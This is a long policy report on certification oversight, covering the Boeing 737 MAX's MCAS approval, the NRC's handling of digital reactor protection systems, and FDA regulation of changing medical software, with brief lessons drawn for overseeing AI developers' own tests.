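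The software estimated how high the nose was from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. The 737 has two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The FAA (2021) listed this reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

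The weakness mattered less in the original design. Boeing intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and the software also required a high g-force reading, so a faulty vane alone could not trigger it. MCAS could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved badly close to a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, dropped the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

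Boeing classified a false activation as "hazardous" at worst, one step below catastrophic. Under the FAA's guidance no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so the higher rating would have ruled out the single sensor. The lower rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice the problem and three to respond. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

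0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who did not react would face the full 2.5 degrees after about nine seconds.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no study that supported it. The three-second part went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. On the MAX, a faulty vane also set off several other warnings at once, and the pilots had to make sense of them while the nose was dropping.

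Boeing also made a questionable calculation. A hazardous failure may occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 10⁻³, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in the unusual flight conditions concerned. The system then needed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁴ to pass:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers objected that this was not standard practice. The calculation makes sense only if a false activation is seriously dangerous in those conditions alone, but both aircraft crashed within minutes of an ordinary take-off.

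Finally, MCAS could act repeatedly. When a pilot used the electric switches to bring the nose back up, the software waited five seconds and then pushed it down again if the vane still gave a high reading. It did this more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia.

### What reached the FAA

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, its inspector general, reconstructed the approval in a timeline (DOT OIG, 2020). The main events below come from Insurance Journal's (2020) account of that timeline and Fierce Sensors' account of the later audit, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

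| When | What happened | What FAA staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Boeing presented the MAX to the FAA | MCAS took up two lines in 482 slides, as a minor change that worked only at high speed |
| 2016 | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it more than four times as powerful | Flight-test staff knew about the wider range, but certification engineers did not |
| Shortly afterwards | The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals | The official who agreed did not know about the changes |
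| By late 2016 | The FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS | Boeing's own unit gave the final approval |
| Early 2019 | FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail after the first crash | Some of them saw for the first time how it worked as a whole |

The written record would not have helped an engineer trying to understand MCAS. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version, and it had spread the description of the system over several documents. Important assumptions, including those about pilots, appeared only in internal Boeing papers. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and received it too late to influence the design.

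After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff wrote in a report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). FAA managers were still reviewing the report when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and they never finalised it.

The changed-product rule also played a part. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate, and the FAA examines only what has changed and whatever the change affects. The MAX was approved through an amendment to a 1967 certificate. Its angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to look at them again, even though they affected MCAS. The technical reviewers recommended extending the rule to parts that affect a change. The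 FAA also relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

### Expertise, information and management

The inquiries describe failures of technical judgement, access to information and independence, and hiring more experts would fix only the first. *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (PBS, 2019) reported that the international reviewers thought the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. Their more specific findings were that the FAA's Boeing office had too few engineers, some of them new to the work, and very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Such specialists could have challenged the four-second assumption, which came from the FAA's own guidance.

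But the reviewers also believed that if FAA technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. On this view, the FAA had people who could have recognised the danger, but they did not have the facts.

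Boeing withheld some of those facts. It had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without costly simulator training. House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, later wrote that a plan to play down MCAS outside the company had involved at least one employee authorised to act for the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

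In other cases, FAA specialists had the facts and the expertise, but their managers did not act on their advice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, includes a former FAA engineer's account of the Boeing 787's certification. A colleague at the agency had warned managers that the aircraft's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire unless it had a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the 787 without one. After battery fires grounded the fleet, the FAA required a steel box vented to the outside, much as the colleague had proposed. Committee staff also reported that managers sidelined senior engineers who raised concerns during the MAX's certification. Such treatment does not explain the approval of MCAS, because the engineers who might have objected did not know how the system had changed.

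The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed regulatory capture. The evidence for this is mixed under Carpenter and Moss's strict test. Industry pressed for more delegation, but Congress also encouraged it in laws passed in 2012 and 2018. The FAA's failure to stop MCAS is weak evidence of capture to the extent that Boeing had kept the facts from the agency. The battery case is better evidence because the agency knew of the danger, though one would still have to show that Boeing's pressure produced the decision.

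### The case for delegation

The Special Committee, which the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, called the certification system effective and warned against dismantling delegation. It reported that the wide range of experts it consulted all said a completely new certificate would not have led to more scrutiny or a safer MAX. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) agreed in its 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. House staff accepted that the aircraft complied with the regulations, but concluded that the system was broken if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

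The committee's evidence is weaker than its conclusions suggest. It described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and many of the people it interviewed had worked within the system. It pointed out that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually bad year, and the figures exclude both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. Safety still improved over the long term, and it kept improving while the FAA was delegating most of its work, so anyone who wants to abolish delegation has to explain why it did not do more harm.

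The sociologist John Downer had offered a more fundamental defence of delegation in *Trust and Technology* (2010), based on a study of FAA certification. He argued that rules and tests cannot settle by themselves whether a complex aircraft is safe. Somebody has to judge whether a test resembles real flight closely enough, or whether engineers have thought of all the important ways a part could fail. People who have worked on the design for years are best placed to judge, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge that they could not write down for a regulator. Because the regulator cannot judge every design, it has to judge the designers and decide whose word to trust. On this argument, even a larger FAA would depend on delegation because of the nature of the technology.

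If Downer is right, the FAA needs to know its designees well, and their employer must not be able to punish them for answering honestly. ODA made both conditions harder to meet. Boeing chose the members of its unit, and a member with a doubt had to try to resolve it within the unit before going to the FAA. Members could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its documented methods, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. When the FAA interviewed members, it found that they had been under undue pressure.

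Downer's argument also covers less of the MAX case than it seems to, because the most important facts about MCAS were not tacit. Boeing could have stated on one page that MCAS relied on a single vane, could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and would do so repeatedly. An FAA engineer would not have needed years at Boeing to see the danger.

### Reform since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of an ODA unit and assign its own safety advisers to them, which restores part of the older system. The act makes it illegal to unduly pressure members. It also stops the FAA from delegating work on critical design features until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave, a direct response to the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Manufacturers must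 adopt formal safety management systems, and their employees gained whistleblower protection. Congress also repealed two provisions of its 2018 law that had encouraged fuller use of delegation.

Implementation of the act was slow. The FAA missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers, and the required expert panel did not meet until March 2023. The panel's findings appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. After more than 250 interviews, the panel concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members by reorganising their management, but that managers could still punish them through pay and furlough rankings. Staff also doubted that they could report safety problems openly and without reprisal.

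The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them, with target dates no later than the end of 2025. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two as open. One is to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and flight operations. The other is to update the changed-product rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The FAA wants to agree on any new rule with foreign authorities so that manufacturers do not face conflicting requirements, which takes time. The unfinished rule matters a great deal because most new airliners are versions of older ones.

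### Relying on AI developers' own tests

AI developers test their own models for much the same reason that Boeing's engineers certified their own aircraft: they know the system best and have the most people. Such tests can be useful. Boeing's simulator test exposed the danger of MCAS years before the crashes, but the FAA never received the result. An overseer that relies on a developer's tests therefore needs the full results, including the bad ones, and staff who can question them.

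Who decides when to test again also matters. Boeing changed MCAS substantially in 2016 and left the old description in its certification plans. An AI developer might test a model that can only answer questions, and later let it send emails and run programs. If the developer alone decides whether that change is significant, the overseer may keep relying on results that no longer apply. Claims that a human supervisor will catch the model's mistakes need the same scrutiny as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, preferably in trials with ordinary users who don't know that a mistake is coming.

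In one respect, a developer's own tests of an AI model offer less assurance than delegated certification did. Boeing's unit members had a legal duty to act for the FAA, which could overturn their decisions and refuse to certify the aircraft. Employees who test an AI model usually work only for the developer. Proposals for industry-funded oversight face the same difficulty. The FAA could also check a company's past assurances against decades of service by similar aircraft. Developers of the most capable AI models have a much shorter record, and a new model may do things that its predecessors could not.

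## Digital controls under nuclear rules written for analogue equipment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, came to accept software partly through process assurance, much as the FAA did. But it also told power companies to show that the reactor would stay safe if the software failed anyway. Approvals of digital safety equipment have been slow and expensive, and many American reactors still rely on analogue safety controls.

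### How identical software defeats redundancy

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Sensors measure variables such as core power and the pressure and temperature of the cooling water. When a reading passes its limit, the system inserts control rods, which stop the nuclear chain reaction. A companion system starts emergency cooling.

Because any part can break, engineers build the same equipment several times over, in separate channels. The digital protection system at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, as described in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, has four channels, each with its own power source. It shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem, so it still works if one channel is dead and doesn't cause an unnecessary shutdown if one sensor is faulty.

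In an analogue channel, an electric current represents the pressure, and a circuit compares it with the limit. Small changes in the current normally produce small changes in the output, so engineers can test a limited number of values and trust the ones in between. A digital channel turns the current into a number and runs a program on it. The program might handle pressures of 150 and 152 bar correctly but fail at 151, and every channel running it would fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables several supposedly independent channels. Analogue channels can also fail together, for example if a technician sets all of them wrongly, but they don't share a hidden programming mistake.

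The beta-factor model is a common way to calculate the effect. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a shared cause, and that a shared cause always disables every channel. Suppose that a channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and that either of two channels can do the job. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail is

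0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures are shared. These disable the system with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the other 95 per cent still have to coincide:

0.00005 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about one failure in 20,000 demands, some 50 times worse. More channels barely help, because the shared fault disables them as well:

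| Arrangement | No shared failures | 5 per cent shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, one needed | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four channels, two needed | about 1 in 250 million | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The result depends heavily on β. In a 1990s analysis of one emergency cooling system for the NRC, raising β from 0.01 to 0.2 made the calculated chance of failure 25 times higher. Yet nobody knows β well for digital equipment. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a June 2026 study by Idaho National Laboratory, collects the values in use. A Norwegian handbook for offshore oil platforms suggests 0.03 for hardwired safety systems and 0.05 for programmable ones, based partly on expert judgement. The Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the power industry, proposed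 0.05 for nuclear plants that follow its design method. Analysts often assume 1.0 for identical software modules. The figures differ so much partly because the lower ones cover every kind of failure, including a burnt-out chip, while 1.0 covers only software faults, which are in every copy.

The main remedy is diversity, which means adding a second system that works differently. If all the digital channels fail together once in 1,000 demands, and a simple hardwired backup also fails once in 1,000, both will fail once in a million, provided their failures have no common cause. The backup is one layer of what nuclear engineers call defence in depth, a series of safeguards that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed.

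### What applicants had to show

Regulators had anticipated the problem in the analogue era. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers to look for faults that could disable several channels together. In its 1971 design criteria, it listed such faults among the matters it had not yet settled, but told applicants to consider them anyway. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital systems, traces the present policy to these documents.

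The NRC decided how to treat software in 1993, while reviewing designs for a new generation of reactors. *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021), which tells the history from the agency's side, reports that NRC staff considered a shared software failure possible but unlikely, and wanted power companies to have a way to cope with it. The commissioners agreed, and let companies analyse such a failure using realistic assumptions, such as the reactor running at its usual pressure, instead of the pessimistic ones required for more likely accidents.

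The requirements changed in these steps:

| Year | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| 1993 | For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the plant could cope if a shared fault disabled the digital system. If not, a different system had to do the job. Operators also needed independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions. |
| 1997 | The same, with evidence that the software came from a disciplined development process |
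| 2018 | For less important systems, a written argument that failure was sufficiently unlikely, based on the design, its quality and its operating history. The company could then often make the change without NRC approval. |
| 2020 | An analysis whose depth matched the system's importance to safety |
| 2023 | The company had prevented a shared fault, the plant could cope with one, or the fault would add little risk |

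The NRC introduced Branch Technical Position 7-19 as part of the 1997 changes, after concluding that the design reviews and tests that worked well for analogue equipment couldn't give enough confidence in a digital system. Process assurance filled part of the gap, but the agency didn't think it was enough. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC later said quality assurance alone had not adequately prevented common-cause failures, even in software developed to high standards. This doubt about relying on quality assurance alone is the main difference between the NRC's approach and the FAA's.

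In the meantime the NRC had asked for outside advice. At the urging of its own advisory committee on reactor safety, it hired the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to study the regulation of digital systems. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) dealt with eight issues:

- the behaviour of digital equipment as a whole system;
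- software quality assurance;
- common-cause software failure;
- methods for assessing safety and reliability;
- the interface between the equipment and its human operators;
- the use of commercial hardware and software not made for nuclear plants;
- case-by-case licensing;
- the adequacy of the technical infrastructure, meaning training, staffing and research plans.

The committee supported the NRC's position that common-cause software failures were credible and that plants needed diversity. It found "no insurmountable barriers" to digital technology in nuclear plants, but concluded that the NRC had to improve its technical infrastructure and that poor communication between specialists was a major obstacle. Different groups used the same terms with different meanings. The 2026 NRC study describes engineers and risk analysts who still misunderstand each other over what counts as a common-cause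 failure.

Power companies remained unhappy with the process. In November 2006 industry representatives told the NRC's commissioners they doubted they could get digital safety systems licensed, and the agency began a project to write clearer guidance. When the project ended in 2011, many companies still said they hesitated to apply. The commissioners ordered a broader plan, which led to the changes of 2018 and 2020.

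These changes let the NRC require less analysis for equipment whose failure would be less serious. Before 2018, a company that wanted digital controls for a cooling unit could not be sure how much it had to prove about common-cause failure. The current guidance contrasts the protection system, which shuts down the reactor, with a chiller that cools the control room. Both count as safety equipment, but if the chiller fails, operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the reactor if necessary. The protection system therefore needs a much more rigorous analysis.

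NRC staff proposed the latest change in August 2022, and the commissioners approved it in May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)* page. For the most important systems, companies may now use risk-informed arguments, which weigh how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. These arguments can work even when nobody knows how often the software fails. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and, even with the digital system dead, operators and other equipment would save the core 99 times out of 100. Software failure during this kind of accident could then damage the core at most once in a million years, however unreliable the software was. The company still has to justify both the pipe-break rate and the 99 per cent success rate, and the success rate may depend on how fast people react, as Boeing's assumptions about MCAS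 did.

### Oconee

Duke Energy's three reactors at Oconee began operating in 1973 and 1974. Manufacturers were ending support for the original analogue equipment, and Duke's licence extension let it run the plant until 2034. In 2003 Duke decided to replace the protection system and the system that starts emergency cooling. It chose Teleperm XS, a digital platform from the French company Areva that the NRC had approved for general use in nuclear safety systems in 2000.

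Duke Energy first applied for approval of the digital upgrade at Oconee in 2006. It withdrew the application because Areva was still designing the hardware and software, and the NRC wanted to review finished documents. Duke held six meetings and calls with the agency over the next year and a half to agree on what a new application should contain. It applied again in January 2008, and the NRC approved the upgrade in January 2010.

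Nuclear Engineering International reported 142 document submissions during those two years, along with 16 supplements to the application and four NRC audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany. The project team answered more than 100 requests for further information and supplied over 38,000 pages, according to POWER's *Top Plant* (2012).

The magazine's account of the delay comes from H. M. Hashemian, who runs a company that tests reactor sensors. He mostly blamed Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-established guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. Areva, for example, wanted to check its software with a simulation tool the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC refused to accept this in place of the usual validation tests, though it later accepted factory tests of the finished equipment to avoid further delay.

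The NRC also contributed to the difficulty, because it had never reviewed a complete digital replacement of this kind and was issuing new guidance while Duke was trying to follow the old. Teleperm XS had changed since 2000, so part of the general approval was out of date. Duke added to its own work by changing its fire-protection rules at the same time, which the American Nuclear Society says proved harder than the company had expected.

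Duke began installing the new systems in 2011, one reactor at a time, and planned to install the last in 2013. The equipment could detect a faulty sensor and check itself continuously, so staff no longer had to test the emergency cooling system by hand every quarter while the reactor was running. Such tests had set off safety equipment by accident. Keeping the analogue system would have avoided new software faults but left the risk of these accidental activations.

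Public accounts of the approval do not give the cost of the Oconee upgrade. Hunton, England and colleagues (2020), in *Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations*, describe an upgrade begun in the 2000s that took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, nearly a tenth of what a reactor at the plant originally cost to build. They do not name the plant, but the description fits Oconee. They say the experience still discouraged other companies two decades later.

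### Waterford and Limerick

In December 2018 the NRC introduced a faster review procedure. A company submits one application instead of two, and the NRC decides earlier in the design process, leaving inspectors to check the finished equipment. The Waterford plant in Louisiana used the procedure to replace the computers that calculate whether the core is within safe limits. It applied in July 2020 and the NRC approved the change in August 2021, according to the NRC's *Licensing and Inspection Lessons Learned from Recent DI&C Modernization* (2022). Waterford already used digital equipment for this job, so the review is a limited test of how the procedure handles a change from analogue to digital.

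In September 2022, Constellation, the owner of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, applied to move several analogue safety systems onto a single digital platform and modernise the control room. The NRC (2026) announced its approval on 5 January 2026. The review took more than three years, longer than Oconee's, despite almost two decades of work to speed up approvals. Limerick's project was larger, so the comparison is not exact, but the reforms did not make major upgrades routine.

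Limerick's design shows how a company can satisfy the diversity requirement. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) lists a separate "diverse protection system" that runs on the plant's ordinary control platform. This backup is also digital and does not have to meet the full standards for safety equipment. The policy allows this if the company can show that the backup is reliable enough and unlikely to fail from the same cause as the main system.

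Constellation estimates that the Limerick retrofit will cost $167 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. The Department of Energy has awarded $50 million towards it, which suggests that companies still consider such projects risky. The NRC called Limerick the first operating plant authorised to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital protection system. It had already called Oconee a first for its integrated system covering shutdown and emergency cooling. Both claims can be true only because Limerick is combining more of its equipment than Oconee did.

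### Countries that moved earlier

By about 2010, all-digital protection systems were operating in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some of these countries had an easier task because they were building new reactors and could design them around digital equipment. American companies built very few reactors after the 1980s, so they mostly had to fit digital systems into old plants. But Sweden and Switzerland also upgraded older reactors, so retrofitting was possible.

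Some of the regulators who approved digital protection were as worried about common-cause failure as the NRC was. The United Kingdom required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, and Finland required one at Olkiluoto 3. A dispute over shutdown software had delayed Canada's Darlington station. In late 2009, shortly before the NRC approved Oconee, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly questioned whether Areva's digital systems were independent of one another.

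The British and Finnish decisions suggest that a regulator can approve a digital system without first settling how reliable its software is, provided the system has a simple backup. The NRC's 1993 policy also allowed this, but companies first had to work through every accident in the safety analysis to find out where they needed a backup. They could spend a great deal of money before they knew whether the NRC would agree.

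### Lack of expertise or justified caution

One explanation for the slow progress in the United States is that the NRC didn't know enough about software to approve digital systems. The 1997 committee's criticism of the agency's technical infrastructure supports this, as does the NRC's still writing guidance during the Oconee review. The delay was expensive. Thomas and Scarola (2018) reported in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that the common-cause problem had led some companies to put off upgrades and maintain analogue equipment at high cost, even as suppliers and spare parts were disappearing.

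But a regulator without expertise would probably not have handled Oconee as the NRC did. The NRC's staff saw that an unreviewed simulation tool could not replace validation tests, and Hashemian, an industry engineer, largely agreed with them. The outside experts of 1997 had endorsed the agency's central policy. Cheap natural gas and subsidised renewable power had also cut into nuclear plants' earnings, so their owners had less reason to risk $200 million on new controls.

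The other explanation is that caution was right because nobody could estimate how often the software would fail. The 2026 NRC study tested whether that is still true by searching the reports that American plants must send to the NRC after significant events. Of 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved digital equipment, 23 with hardware failures and 20 with software failures. Digital faults caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns. These shutdowns cost money, but they leave the reactor in a safer state. A protection system that fails to act is far more dangerous, and the number of shutdowns is little help in estimating how often that would happen.

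The researchers also examined an industry database with a lower reporting threshold. It held 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that probably involved digital equipment. More than half affected radiation monitors or the plant's main data-processing computer, neither of which shuts down the reactor. The records gave no known cause for 61 per cent of the software failures and 88 per cent of the hardware failures.

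Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate. An analyst has to divide the failures by the number of demands or hours of operation, and the database does not record these for software. It also does not identify which devices run which programs, so software that has never failed does not appear in it. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that the data can help analysts classify events and choose what to examine, but cannot yet support the kind of reliability estimates that analysts routinely make for pumps and valves.

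Common-cause failure is a practical concern. A Brookhaven National Laboratory review, summarised in the 2026 study, found 97 events involving digital equipment in American plants between 2005 and early 2016. It classed 18 of them as actual or potential common-cause failures. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, for instance, a hardware fault in the computers that protect the core could have affected several channels.

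Testing can supply some of the missing evidence because a protection system, like the slow systems Butler and Finelli describe, is needed only rarely. About 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about 3 million. If the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, a company can therefore support a modest claim about its software's reliability and rely on a different backup for the rest.

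The lack of a failure rate is a good argument for a backup but a weaker one for keeping analogue equipment, which also fails and becomes harder to repair each year. The rate is missing partly because of the delay. The 2026 study covers only American plants, which have installed few digital protection systems and so have little experience to report. This resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. Data from countries with decades of digital operation could help, though their equipment and reporting rules differ.

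On balance, the NRC was right to worry about shared software faults and to ask for diversity. But for about 25 years it failed to tell companies clearly, and in advance, how much evidence would be enough, especially for minor systems. That failure also reflected a lack of expertise, specifically in applying a sound policy to particular cases.

### AI at the NRC

In 2023 the NRC published a strategic plan for AI through 2027, to prepare the agency to review AI in nuclear plants, train its staff, and work with other regulators. The plan distinguishes between systems that only give people information, systems that make decisions with a person watching, and fully autonomous systems.

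A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, then looked for gaps in the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its rules. Many of the gaps it reported in 2024 came from assumptions that were reasonable for older equipment. Some guides assume that a person will carry out an action. Others focus on testing before a plant starts up, which would not be enough for an AI model whose performance could change in service.

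Also in 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advised developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much the system can do without a person. The plan, the gap review and the principles set no binding requirements, and they do not specify what evidence would justify using AI to shut down a reactor.

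The policy on common-cause failure offers a starting point. Four copies of one neural network would all make the same mistakes, so they would protect against those mistakes no better than one copy. Two networks with different designs might still fail together if they had learned from the same data. A conventional backup would be much easier to defend, and it would let the NRC approve an AI system without knowing exactly how often the AI fails. Someone would still have to judge whether the backup could handle everything the AI might do wrong, including starting equipment at the wrong time.

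That takes experienced staff, and the NRC has been losing them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and cut its workforce. In June he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. Well over a hundred employees left during 2025. The NRC says the reforms will make it more efficient, and deadlines may force it to state its requirements earlier, which would have helped Duke. But 18 months for an entire reactor is less than half the time the agency spent on Limerick's controls. If reviewers run out of time, they may have to choose between refusing an unfamiliar system and relying on the applicant's assurances.

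## Approving medical software that changes after approval

Medical software changes much more often than the protection software in a nuclear plant, which may stay the same for decades. A company that sells a program for reading X-rays may correct faults every few weeks, and if the program contains a neural network, the company can retrain it whenever it collects more images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, works under a 1976 law that Congress wrote with physical products in mind. The agency examines one version of a device and allows the company to sell that version.

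If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. For the most common kind of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its model every month would have three newer versions by then. Delay can hurt patients if the new version corrects a dangerous fault, but changes also introduce faults. When the FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it blamed software for 242. In 192 of those, the fault came from a change the company made after the product first went on sale.

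### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam fired without the target, it would hit the patient directly. The previous model from its manufacturer, AECL, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

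At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, operators twice typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction finished within that time, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through one routine, and whenever it was zero, the software skipped its check of the turntable.

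The FDA had allowed AECL to sell the Therac-25 because it resembled the company's earlier models. At the time, the agency had no standard list of software records that manufacturers had to submit. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL's first safety analysis excluded the software. During the investigation, AECL's quality manager told hospitals that the company had tested its corrections but had not documented the tests. The FDA waited more than a year for documentation of the software.

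FDA staff could find mistakes in the documents AECL did send. One reviewer noticed that test results meant to prove a correction worked showed that it did not, and AECL answered that a technician had filled in the form wrongly. But an FDA director wrote in an internal memo in February 1987 that it was "impossible" for the agency's device centre to find every way the software might fail. Testing could not prove the software safe either, because the faulty machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident.

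The FDA therefore required hardware safeguards. It declared the machine defective, recommended that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment, and rejected AECL's repair plan until the company added a lock that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in the right position. The final plan, of July 1987, also included a circuit that stopped the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too strong. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. The NRC later asked for backups in nuclear plants for the same reason.

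In the following years the FDA also adopted process assurance. In 1991 it issued guidance on which software records its reviewers should request, with more to be requested if a failure could do serious harm. A 1996 regulation required companies to control and document the design of most devices, including their software. A 1990 law made hospitals report deaths that a device may have caused, which previously only manufacturers and importers had to do.

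A hardware lock worked on the Therac-25 because a switch can check the position of a turntable. For software that reads X-rays, the FDA has to rely much more on evidence about the program itself, because no such device can check whether a reading is correct.

### Clearance by comparison

The evidence a company must provide depends on its route to market:

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
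|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The device is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is reasonably safe and effective, under conditions that then apply to later devices of the same kind |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, usually on the basis of clinical trials |

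Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list (96 per cent) had come through it.

To qualify, a device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, known as its predicate. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness and the company has data showing that it performs as well as the predicate. For image-reading software, those data often come from a test on stored images, which can measure how often the program agrees with expert readers but not whether patients do better when a hospital uses it.

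The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with something older. Suppose the FDA clears a program that lets radiologists measure spots on a lung scan. A second company gets clearance for a program that outlines the spots using fixed rules, citing the first as its predicate. A third program uses a neural network to outline them, and a fourth uses one to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Each step looks small, but the last program does a job that the FDA did not consider when it reviewed the first. Performance can also slip along the chain. Suppose the first program finds 95 per cent of tumours, and reviewers accept each successor as equivalent although its detection rate is two percentage points lower than its predicate's. The fifth successor then finds 85 per cent.

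In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the chains of predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these AI devices descended from a device that did not use AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed often changed from one device in the chain to the next.

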